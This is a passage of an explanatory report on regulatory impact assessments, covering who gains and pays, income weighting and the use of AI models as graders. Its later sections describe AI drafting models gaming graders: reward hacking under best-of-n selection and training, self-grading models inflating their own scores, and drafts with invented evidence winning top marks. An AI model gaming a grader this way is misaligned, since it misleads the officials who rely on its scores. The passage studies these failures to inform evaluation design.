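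Scorecards could reduce the bias by giving credit for fully describing the effects that the RIA does not monetise. Cecot and Hahn recommend clearly identifying any such effect that matters to the agency's conclusion. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes guidance that could serve as a standard. It would require an agency that cannot put a probability on an outcome to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, summarise the credible evidence and give its own evaluation.

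A model could write four plausible paragraphs to meet that standard, so a scorecard should also require a break-even figure wherever an important effect has no price. The grader can check the division in seconds. Someone who knows about air pollution still has to judge whether 11.5 deaths a year is likely, but the grader can at least use the figure to work out which expert to ask.

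## Who gains and who pays

Suppose the warehouse agency commissions the missing health study and corrects its RIA. The RIA now shows savings of $150 million a year for owners, $120 million of harm to nearby residents, and net benefits of $30 million. Every important effect has a dollar value, and the rule passes. But if 50,000 owners share the savings and 400,000 residents share the harm, the average owner gains $3,000 a year, the average resident loses $300, and eight times as many people lose as gain.

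### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Very few regulations qualify, because almost any rule harms somebody, if only by raising the prices they pay. Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, in *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (2016), explain that cost-benefit analysis relies on a weaker standard, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939 and 1940. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay the compensation, and the test assumes that paying it would cost nothing beyond the compensation itself.

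The warehouse rule passes this test. Owners could pay residents $135 million a year, which would leave each group $15 million better off. The rule doesn't require them to, and the net benefits in the RIA would be the same whether they paid or not.

The test is easier to defend for a long series of rules than for a single one, since people who lose from one rule may gain from the next. But Robinson and colleagues point out that the effects of several rules can reinforce each other. People who live beside warehouses may also live beside motorways and factories, and lose each time. An agency needs figures for each group to tell which is happening. It has a reason to collect them under Executive Order 12866, whose definition of net benefits includes "distributive impacts" and "equity".

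### How rarely RIAs show effects on each group

Few agencies produce such figures. Robinson and colleagues read the analyses of 24 major American health and safety rules from fiscal years 2010 to 2013, all of which estimated both costs and benefits. Three, all for air pollution rules, showed how reductions in health risk were distributed across groups defined by characteristics such as race, income or education. None of the 24 showed how costs were distributed among such groups, so none could show whether the poor, for example, gained or lost overall. Agencies often just stated that a rule complied with the executive orders on children's health and environmental justice (the exposure of poor and minority communities to pollution) because they did not expect it to harm those groups.

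A larger review gave similar results. Cecot and Hahn (2022), in *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, searched 187 American analyses from October 2003 to January 2021 for words such as "equity", "minority" and "subgroup", then read the passages they found. About 20% of the analyses estimated some benefits for a particular group and 19% estimated some costs, but the cost estimates were usually for groups of firms. Only two analyses estimated net benefits for a demographic group. The 187 were among the most complete analyses available, since Cecot and Hahn included only those that monetised some costs and some benefits. Practice varied more between agencies than between presidents.

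The newest international figures come from Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* They cover 907 assessments from 2016 to 2020:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments in the sample | 200 | 489 | 218 |
| Analysed effects on a demographic group | 17 (9%) | 28 (6%) | 15 (7%) |
| Gave net benefits for a group | 2 | 0 | 1 |
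| Used income weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two American cases were a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and the withdrawal of that rule. The European case was about limits on workers' exposure to carcinogens.

The percentages are not comparable across the three columns. In the American sample, the researchers read only the 45 assessments they could find that monetised some costs and benefits. The 17 distributional analyses are 38% of those 45, and the 9% figure assumes that the other 155 assessments contained none. For Britain and the EU, the researchers ran a keyword search on every assessment and read the ones it flagged. The finding that almost no assessments reported net benefits by group is more reliable, because an agency cannot calculate them without monetising both costs and benefits.

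Political pressure changed the text of American analyses more than the numbers. President Biden made equity a priority, and Cecot and colleagues checked 21 analyses from his first two fiscal years. Eight discussed effects on a demographic group, seven of them under the heading of environmental justice. None of the 21 gave net benefits for a specific group.

### Tracing costs from firms to people

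Health benefits go directly to people, but compliance costs fall first on firms, which may pass them on to customers through higher prices, to workers through lower wages or to owners through lower profits. Savings from deregulation spread in the same ways. The warehouse example assumes that owners keep all $150 million, but competition might force them to cut their charges, which would pass some of the money to shoppers.

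American law requires agencies to consider a rule's costs to small firms and to state, local and tribal governments, but not to households at different income levels. Cecot's *An Equity Blindspot* finds that agencies give very little attention to who ultimately bears regulatory costs. Cordes's *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) suggests adapting the methods that the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office already use to work out who really pays a tax.

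Whether a group gains from a rule can depend on the dollar value the agency assigns to the benefit, even when the agency knows who receives it. Cecot and Hahn describe a study by the legal scholar Daniel Hemel of a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in cars. The rule gave poorer people net benefits when Hemel used the standard value for each life saved, but net costs when he used a lower value to reflect what people on low incomes would pay for the extra safety. The rule was expected to save more lives among poorer people, but they had to pay for the cameras out of smaller incomes.

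Lack of data only partly explains the omissions. Robinson and colleagues suggest that agencies may also fear what a distributional analysis would reveal, or assume the effects are too small to matter. The researchers could not establish how much each reason contributed because agency staff would not speak on the record.

### What scorecards award for distribution

The Report Card has no separate criterion for distributional effects. The costs criterion covers five aspects, one of which is who bears the costs, so a complete answer on that aspect is worth one point out of 30. Graders also assessed how well each RIA showed who would receive the benefits. If this aspect has a similar share of the benefits criterion, distribution accounts for about two of the 30 points, or 7%.

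Agencies lost many of those points. In Cecot and Hahn's account of the results, 27 of the 130 RIAs had a reasonably thorough discussion of who would benefit, and 40 had one of who would pay. They add that the meaning of "reasonably thorough" is unclear, and that Ellig does not report whether any RIA covered both benefits and costs for the same group. An RIA could earn credit by naming the patients who benefit and, separately, the industry that pays, without showing whether any group's benefits exceed its costs.

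Other scorecards give distribution even less weight. Cecot and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of assessments across countries left it out. The three ratings that decide whether a British assessment is red or green cover effects on small firms, but there is no equivalent test for effects on poorer households.

The corrected warehouse RIA might earn both points on the Report Card by stating clearly that owners gain and residents lose. That would be a fair mark for the analysis, but an official couldn't tell from the score that those residents are poor. Figures for the average gain or loss at each income level would show this, and a grader could check whether those figures add up to the RIA's totals.

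### Weighting each dollar by income

Income weights bring distribution into the total itself. They rest on the idea that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income. An analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by

w = (reference income / own income)^ε

The reference income is usually the national median. The exponent ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 0, every dollar counts equally, as in an ordinary RIA. If ε is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the reference income, and if ε is 1.4, it counts about 2.6 times as much.

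Suppose that warehouse owners have incomes of $120,000, residents have incomes of $30,000, the reference income is $75,000 and ε is 1.4. The weights are:

- Owners: (75,000 / 120,000)^1.4 = 0.52
- Residents: (75,000 / 30,000)^1.4 = 3.61

The owners' $150 million of savings becomes about $78 million, and the residents' $120 million of harm becomes about $433 million. The net benefit of $30 million becomes a net loss of about $355 million.

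The $355 million loss is measured in dollars as valued by someone with the reference income, so it is not an amount of cash that anyone loses. It would be about $98 million if the reference income were $30,000. Changing the reference income scales the savings and the harm by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. The result depends instead on the income gap. Owners earn four times as much as residents, so a resident's dollar counts for 4^1.4, or about seven, of an owner's. Since the savings are only 1.25 times the harm, the rule would fail at any elasticity above about 0.16.

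The result is less robust for the option that keeps monitoring near homes. This option saves owners $110 million and causes $20 million of harm. It has a weighted loss of about $15 million at an elasticity of 1.4, but a weighted gain of about $2.5 million at 1.2. The loss at 1.4 becomes a gain of about $11 million if half the savings reach customers who earn $75,000.

Multiplying harm to health by 3.61 could adjust for residents' low incomes twice, because American agencies already value a reduced risk of death at the same average amount for everyone. Robinson and colleagues note that this average probably overstates what poorer people would pay. The 2023 White House guidance that introduced income weights avoided the double adjustment by exempting risks of death. If all the harm from the warehouse rule consisted of deaths, and the agency left it unweighted, the rule would still show a loss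 of about $42 million.

### The rise and fall of the 2023 guidance

That guidance revised Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for writing RIAs. The original 2003 version calls for a separate description of how costs and benefits are distributed, but it gives little instruction on how to produce one and does not mention weights.

President Biden ordered changes to regulatory review in 2023, and the budget office published a draft circular that April and the final version in November. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision let agencies choose whether to use weights. The recommended elasticity was 1.4, but agencies could use another value if it better suited a particular analysis. Agencies that used weights still had to publish the unweighted total, but they could present the weighted total as their main estimate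 unless it was less informative about the rule's effects on welfare.

The budget office justified the change partly by saying that Britain had used weighted analysis "for two decades". The British Treasury's guide recommends weights, with an elasticity of 1.3, but Cecot and colleagues found them in only five of 489 British assessments, all from the same department. Four of the five concerned energy subsidies or the minimum wage, which were meant to move money to poorer people. The fifth, on home energy efficiency, did not disclose its weights. British departments may use weights more often for spending and tax decisions, which the study did not cover.

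The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which set the ten-for-one target for removing rules. It also told the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Cecot and colleagues could not check how many agencies had used the weights, because the official report covering that period had not appeared.

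The 2003 version is still in force, according to Cordes. An American agency should therefore describe who gains and who loses, whether a person or a model drafts the RIA, but it has no official weights to apply.

### The argument over weights

Supporters of weights argue that an unweighted total favors people with more money. Agencies value many benefits by what people would pay for them, and richer people can pay more. Without weights, a rule that protects one expensive house can count for more than a rule that protects several cheap ones. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights count everyone's welfare equally, because a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. The Economic Policy Institute called the omission of diminishing marginal utility "a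 clear empirical flaw" in much cost-benefit analysis.

Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, doubts that the evidence is so clear. He considers it more a subjective view than an empirical finding that a person values an extra dollar less as they grow richer, though it may seem reasonable. It also does not follow from this view that one person's dollar is worth more than another's.

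Very low incomes also produce extreme weights. Under the warehouse formula, someone with an income of $10,000 would have a weight of nearly 17. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth paper acknowledges that such weights could make effects on everyone else seem irrelevant and recommends keeping them between 0.2 and 5. These limits would not affect the warehouse result.

Many economists would rather help poorer people through taxes and benefits, because a cash payment can go only to the poor, whereas a pollution rule helps rich and poor people in the same area. In principle, the government could adopt the warehouse rule, tax the owners and pay the residents, and both groups would be better off. But somebody has to pass the tax, and Robinson and colleagues describe tax and income-support systems as extremely difficult to reform. Adjusting them after every rule would also be costly. Cecot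 and colleagues cite evidence that the public is often more willing to redistribute by other means. The case for leaving redistribution to taxes is therefore strongest when an actual payment accompanies the rule.

Hemel (2024) argues in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* that giving larger net benefits to people with lower incomes through a rule slightly weakens the incentive to earn more, much as an income tax does. As a result, people work a little less and pay less tax. The 2023 circular counted the gain from redistribution but not this loss, and Hemel warned that a court could overturn a rule if the agency ignored the loss.

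He proposes estimating the loss with a method from tax economics. Suppose a rule has the same effect on incentives as raising the tax rate from 30% to 31%. People keep 69 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of 1.4%. If taxable income falls by a quarter as much, or 0.357%, $100 billion of income shrinks by about $357 million, and the government loses about $107 million in tax. The warehouse rule moves money from poorer to richer people, so this effect would probably count slightly in the rule's favour.

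Another objection is that a weighted total hides political choices inside a technical calculation. The Mercatus Center and Cordes want RIAs to show who gains and who loses separately from the total, and to leave the weighing to decision-makers. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, also favours showing net benefits by group but would base the main estimate on conventional market values.

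The British minimum wage assessments show why this worries critics. In 2020, the department put the cost to businesses at £1.7 billion. It weighted the benefit to workers, arriving at £2 billion, but did not weight the costs. Weighting them too might have strengthened the case if they fell on wealthy owners, or weakened it if firms passed them on to poorer customers. Readers couldn't tell which, because the department had not worked out who bore the costs.

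An agency with a preferred answer could also try different elasticities, income figures and assumptions about who receives the savings, and a language model could run hundreds of combinations in minutes. Either of two plausible changes would reverse the result for the option that keeps monitoring near homes. If the agency published the unweighted total and the effects on each group, critics could redo the calculation with their own weights, so even supporters of weighting have good reason to ask for those figures first.

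John Graham, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, proposed a test that uses the same figures but no weights. As Robinson and colleagues describe it, a rule should have positive net benefits both for society as a whole and for the most disadvantaged group, such as households below the poverty line. If the residents are that group, the warehouse rule fails. The option that keeps monitoring near homes also fails unless owners compensate the residents for the remaining $20 million of harm, which would still leave the owners with $90 million.

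## AI models as graders

An official with hundreds of AI-drafted RIAs to review will not have time to work out who gains and who loses from each rule. If models write drafts faster than people can read them, models will probably apply the scorecard too. The US Office of Advocacy has already used AI to sort the small-business certifications it checked.

AI models can review policy documents cheaply and quickly. Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, spent €447 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o answer survey questions about 845 government innovation policies, or about €0.53 per policy. Bernstein, Waterman and colleagues, in *Improving Conservation Efficiency*, estimate that a model can cut the time needed to review each additional groundwater plan by a factor of 240. Their model agreed with human reviewers 73% of the time.

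### How an AI grader works

The model receives the document, the criteria, the scale and instructions for applying them. It returns a score and a short reason for each criterion. The instructions can also require a quotation from the document, so that a person can check the evidence without reading the whole RIA.

For the warehouse RIA, an evaluator might prompt the model to score the RIA's assessment of the rule's costs from 0 to 5. The model might return a 3, quote the table of administrative costs and explain that the agency counted them in full. That explanation would be accurate, but the RIA would still omit the harm to residents.

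*AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies* (Thevenard, 2026) recommends narrow questions and cautious defaults. Thevenard had a model classify comments on proposals by Brazil's telecommunications regulator, using written definitions and examples. The model had to record unclear comments as containing no clear signal. Thevenard then checked samples of the results, including comments in which the model had found nothing, because checking only the positive findings would never reveal passages it had missed.

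The wording of a grader's instructions affects the score. *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance* (2025), which tests a chatbot for regulatory compliance, tells its grader not to penalize correct answers for being long, and its prompt generally encourages more detail. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tells its graders to be strict and to give zero for any calculation with the wrong result. The same model could give an RIA different scores under these two prompts.

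Long documents can also be a problem. When a source text exceeded 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Cole and colleagues split it into pieces, had GPT-4o summarise each piece, and took the survey answers from the summaries. A grader that works this way can judge only what is in the summaries. Newer models can read longer documents in one go, but RIAs often come with technical appendices that are longer still.

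### How closely AI graders match experts

Bao and colleagues report one of the closest matches between AI and expert graders. They tested how well models understand American and Chinese policies, and had other models grade the open-ended answers from 0 to 5. The graders compared each answer with a reference answer divided into key points, and gave partial credit for each point it matched. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with those of PhD candidates in public policy. The average gap was 0.42 points, and 94% of the scores were within one point of the expert's. Bao and colleagues do not state how many answers this comparison covered.

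Bao and colleagues attribute the close match mainly to the key points, which makes the result hard to apply to RIAs because nobody has a reference answer that lists everything a good warehouse RIA should contain. Correlation also measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. An AI grader that gave every RIA two points more than a human did would correlate perfectly with the human, but could pass many drafts that the human would fail.

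Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, found a much larger gap. They entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

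| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions, out of 30 (committee / GPT-4o) | Style and language, out of 10 (committee / GPT-4o) | Total, out of 100 (committee / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

With a pass mark of 50, the committee failed all three judgments and GPT-4o passed them easily. The committee found that the judgments cited provisions that did not exist and real ones that did not apply. GPT-4o overlooked most of these faults and barely distinguished the best judgment from the worst. The sample is tiny, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the result shows that a grader can fail to use the right answer even when it is in the prompt.

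Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *AIReg-Bench*. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and steered about two thirds of them towards breaching the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply, on a scale from 1 to 5, and ten models did the same. Weighted kappa between a model and the median human rating ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rating was within one point of the median for 113 of the 120 excerpts.

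Gemini's higher kappa does not show that it grades better than the Report Card's economists, whose kappa before discussion was 0.45. Marino and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises a two-point gap four times as heavily as a one-point gap, and the median of three ratings is steadier than one person's score. *ES-Trace* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring people and a model on the same documents, in which developers of code-writing models disclose how ethically they sourced their material. On 80 items, two human graders gave identical scores 79% of the time, and the AI grader matched a human 69% of the time. The difference in weighted kappa was not statistically significant, but with such a small sample, the AI grader could still be substantially worse.

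The task closest to grading an RIA comes from health economics. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) turned each item of a 26-item reporting checklist into a yes/no question. GPT-4o answered the questions for 110 published economic evaluations, and two reviewers rated every answer. GPT-4o's answers were 78% accurate by the harsher rating and 95% accurate by the more lenient one.

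These figures may be too favourable because the reviewers judged GPT-4o's answers, with its reasons and quotations, instead of first completing the checklist themselves. Someone who has read a plausible reason for a "yes" may be more likely to agree with it. The reviewers also gave different ratings to a quarter of the answers. However, GPT-4o scored more strictly than the reviewers, with a median total of 17 out of 26, compared with 18 to 21 based on their ratings.

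### Checking the text and judging the substance

These results may be mixed because AI graders do best when they can check a criterion against the text, and worst when they need to know whether a claim is true or whether an omission matters. None of the studies was designed to test this, but several include useful comparisons.

The Polish study is the clearest example. Besides grading the exam, GPT-4o extracted formal details from 101 procurement cases, such as the date of the appeal and whether the appellant had paid the fee, with an average accuracy of 97% to 98%. Yet the same model gave 28 out of 30 points for legal citations that experts considered worthless.

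The innovation survey shows a similar pattern. Cole and colleagues report agreement of 84% to 95% between GPT-4o and the national experts who normally fill in the survey. That figure overstates the agreement, because a policy counted as a match if GPT-4o and the experts had at least one label in common. GPT-4o also had more chances to match, because it assigned 2,336 labels for types of policy instrument, compared with the experts' 1,281. The results for individual labels are more informative, with high agreement for clearly defined labels, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, and low agreement for broad ones, such as "public research debates".

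In *CAIRNS* (2025), which covers answers to questions about adapting farming to climate change, AI graders agreed with experts more on citations and structure than on specificity and comprehensiveness. *CHASE* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.58 between human and AI ratings of factual accuracy, completeness and usefulness, based on 60 documents. Most Report Card criteria are more like completeness than citation format.

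To notice an omission, a grader has to think of something the document does not mention. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with privacy impact assessments, which American agencies publish for systems that hold personal data. The researchers removed the agency's own risk analysis from 73 assessments and asked five models to identify the risks from the system's description. The best performer, GPT-5.4 mini, found 42% of the risks the agencies had listed, and 44% of the risks it proposed matched one the agencies had listed.

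The models found familiar risks more easily. Across the five models, the miss rate was 31% for security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91% for obstacles to people seeing, correcting or challenging their own records. The difference is large, even though the models were not the strongest available and some of the unmatched risks may have been real ones that the agency had overlooked. Pollution is a familiar risk, so a good model might well notice that the warehouse RIA leaves out harm to health. It would be less likely to think of keeping the current monitoring near homes, because that depends on the details of this rule.

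Two results complicate the explanation. GPT-4o was poor at checking whether an evaluation discusses distributional effects, which a grader should be able to do by reading it. On that item and one about involving patients, it gave credit to only 10% to 12% of the papers that deserved it by the harsher ratings, and to about half by the more lenient ones. On the item about uncertainty, it recognised 95% even by the harsher ratings. Papers may describe effects on different groups in too many ways for a single question to cover. An AI grader could therefore give an agency no credit for working out who gains and who loses from a rule.

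The other awkward result is the high agreement between people and models in the AI Act test, which called for legal judgement. However, the breaches in that test were in the text, and the systems were fictional, so nobody had to check whether a real one worked as its documentation claimed. With an RIA, people and models could agree completely about its description of catfish or warehouses and both be wrong about the facts.

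Narrower questions can turn some judgements into checks of the text. "Does the RIA estimate how much emissions will rise if owners monitor less?" is much easier to answer reliably than "How well does the RIA assess costs?" But someone who understands the rule has to write the narrower question, and a standard scorecard cannot include such questions for every rule.

### Length, tone and a model's own writing

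An AI grader's errors may also depend on how a document is written. Karp and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI graders favour long answers and text written by language models, and that the scores they give can change with the wording of the prompt. According to the surveys they cite, using a larger model is not enough to eliminate these biases.

GPT-4o may have shown the preference for length in the exam. It gave the highest mark to Claude's judgment, which was the longest at more than 3,500 words, although the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. A confident tone may also have mattered. The committee admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound until they read the reasoning closely. Polished legal prose may have swayed GPT-4o, but an inability to check the law would also explain its marks.

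Favouritism towards a model's own writing is harder to establish. GPT-4o gave GPT-4.1, its successor from the same developer, a slightly lower mark than it gave Claude. Bao and colleagues measured a related effect by having models write and answer exam questions. GPT-4o answered 82% of its own questions correctly, compared with 75% of those from a mixed group of models. But Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on its own questions, with 69% correct compared with 84%. Although the models were answering questions rather than grading, the results suggest that familiarity with a style does not affect every model in the same way.

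Some AI models give higher ratings than human graders do. In the AI Act test, o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts above the human median and only 2% below it. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.46 points too high on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.23 points too low. If GPT-4o overrated all six Report Card criteria by the same amount, it would add nearly three points to an RIA's total. That would raise the warehouse RIA from 14 to about 17, above the average for RIAs written by officials. Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" ratings, which reduced the overrating but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure.

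If an AI grader is too generous by the same amount on every draft, the error does little damage because an agency can measure it and subtract it. A preference for long or AI-written text is worse because it changes how the drafts rank. That preference would raise scores most for regulatory impact assessments that an agency had used a model to expand. These errors can grow if the drafter revises the text to raise its score.

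### The missing test on RIAs

No published study appears to have used an AI model to reproduce Report Card scores or the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's verdicts. The nearest precedents involve other official documents. Fu, Wang and Li (2024) had ChatGPT evaluate ten climate change plans, and its results matched those of human coders 68% of the time on average. Cilliers (2025) used customised versions of ChatGPT to identify which parts of a development proposal would require an environmental impact assessment. These versions improved with each revision but struggled with large, complicated proposals.

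Results from other fields are a poor substitute for testing models on RIAs. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) notes that when models grade academic research, the correlation between their scores and human scores varies substantially between disciplines and with the type of text the models receive.

Researchers already have most of what they need to test a model as a grader. Ellig reports on 130 rules with human scores for all six Report Card criteria. Researchers could give a model the same public record and written guidelines that the human graders had, then compare the scores criterion by criterion. Comparing only the totals could miss that a model was too generous on costs and too harsh on alternatives. To meet the standard, the model would have to agree with the human scores as closely as two people agreed with each other before discussing their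 scores, measured with the same version of kappa.

A sample of 130 rules would be large enough to be useful. If the correlation on a criterion were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.85. With 30 rules, it would run from about 0.62 to 0.90, too wide to distinguish a mediocre grader from an excellent one.

Keeping the scores from the model is harder. The Mercatus Center published its scores years ago, so a model may have learned them in training, and a close match could reflect memory instead of judgement. Dooling and Hickman's planned scores for tax rules would allow a cleaner test if a model graded the same rules before the scores were published. A test against the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's verdicts would need the drafts that the Board saw, since departments revise them afterwards.

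A grader might pass this test only by copying the human graders' mistakes, or fail it despite sometimes being right when it disagrees with them. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, 2026), five models and three trained people labeled 2,560 messages from teachers and other educators. The people's labels overlapped much more with each other than with the models', but an expert who judged the labels without knowing their source preferred the models' almost as often as the people's. When a model and a human grader disagree about an RIA, an economist should likewise choose between their scores without knowing which is which.

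Researchers should also alter some of the RIAs. They could delete an estimate of harm to health, replace a real reference with an invented one, or double the length of a section without adding any analysis. A good grader would lower the score after the first two changes and keep it the same after the third. Human graders should score the altered versions too, because they might also miss the invented reference.

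## Drafts optimised to score well

Researchers who test a grader by altering RIAs can test it only on the faults they think of. A grader could catch all of those faults and still fail once someone uses its scores to improve drafts, because the drafts will then change in whatever ways raise the score.

The simplest way for an agency to use the scores is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes many drafts and the agency keeps the one with the highest score. The agency could also have the model revise a draft using the grader's comments until the draft reaches a pass mark. Or a developer could train the drafting model on the scores, adjusting it after each batch of drafts so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

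All three make the score a target, although it is only a measurable proxy for quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Specification gaming, which researchers call reward hacking when it arises in training, means doing well on the stated measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. It requires no intent. An official who ticks a box usually knows that the analysis is missing, but a model may produce empty text merely because similar text scored well before.

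### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 versions of the warehouse RIA and the agency keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true quality are both normally distributed across drafts (they follow a bell curve), with a correlation of 0.5. The expected gains over an average draft, in standard deviations, are:

- gain in score = m(n)
- gain in quality = ρ × m(n)

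Here m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation. For 16 drafts, m is 1.77, so the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and quality by 0.88. For 100 drafts, the score rises by 2.51 and quality by 1.25.

The chosen draft is better than a typical one, but by only half as much as its score suggests, because the grader tends to have overrated the draft that scores highest. The highest-scoring of the 16 drafts has about a one in six chance of being worse than the average draft. Going from 16 drafts to 100 takes six times as much drafting and grading but adds only 0.37 standard deviations of quality.

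If the standard deviation of the scores is three points, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would raise the warehouse RIA's score from 14 to about 19 out of 30. An official who compared that with the 15.4 average for human-written RIAs would overestimate how much the analysis had improved.

This simple model fits real AI systems well. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large model in place of human judgement, trained smaller graders on the large model's preferences, and optimised another model's responses against those graders. Quality rose much as it would if the graders were using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. The formula they derived explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also implies that optimising harder stops helping at a limit set by how many comparisons the grader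 has learned from. Experts have scored few RIAs, so a grader trained on them might reach that limit early.

### When quality falls

In the calculation above, quality lags behind the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the score equals true quality plus an independent error and both are normally distributed. Other kinds of error can lead to worse results.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to best-of-n selection as n grows. If the grader's errors are normally distributed, quality keeps rising. If large errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off. If very large errors are more common still, the chosen draft is eventually no better than a random one.

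Quality can even fall below the average if the grader makes its largest errors on the worst drafts. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a bad draft that the grader greatly overrated than from a good draft.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft could make invented evidence more common in RIAs. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an invented health study impressive enough to earn the top score. An agency that asks for a single draft has a 1% chance of getting one with an invented study. The chance rises to 15% if it chooses the best of 16 drafts, and to 63% if it chooses the best of 100. A spot check of drafts taken at random before selection could easily miss the flaw, even when it appears in most of the drafts the agency ends up using.

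A grader's agreement with experts on ordinary documents is therefore only limited reassurance. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the grader had a rank accuracy of 83%, yet selecting by its scores lowered quality. Such failures were rare in real data. Across 65 combinations of task and AI grader, with 32 candidate answers per question, Gui and colleagues found them only in code generation. A program could verify the answers to those tasks, but it can't verify an RIA.

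The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-3 generation. They treated the scores of one large grader as the truth and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then optimised a model's responses against a small grader and checked the results with the large one. These curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
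- training: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far optimisation has moved the responses from those of the original model. The constant α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects the later damage. For best-of-n selection, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If quality peaked at 100 drafts, an agency would have to choose among about five million to lose the whole gain. Training is riskier because it can move a model much further from its starting point, although it does less damage over the same distance.

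Gao and colleagues think quality fell mainly because the optimised responses no longer resembled the examples the small graders were trained on. If longer answers were always better in those examples, the grader would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Quality fell less with larger graders and those trained on more data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true quality similarly rises and then collapses under best-of-n selection and a related method.

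### Revising a draft until it passes

An agency could use a single chatbot to draft an RIA, grade it against the scorecard and revise it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar arrangement on 23 college application essays. The same model acted as author and grader for five rounds of revision, using a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version on the same rubric, seeing one essay at a time.

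With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation, the item a grader can most easily check from the text alone.

The conversation history seems to have distorted the grading. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores similar to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and grader saw different numbers of earlier drafts. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the later rounds. The sample was small, and both models are old, so current models may do better.

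### Training a model on its scores

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most detailed evidence on training. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions about medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and an AI grader decided whether each criterion applied to the answer. The reward was:

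R = (Σ w × g for desirable criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) for undesirable criteria) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets desirable criteria worth five of eight points and avoids an undesirable property worth two earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

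Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both against a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

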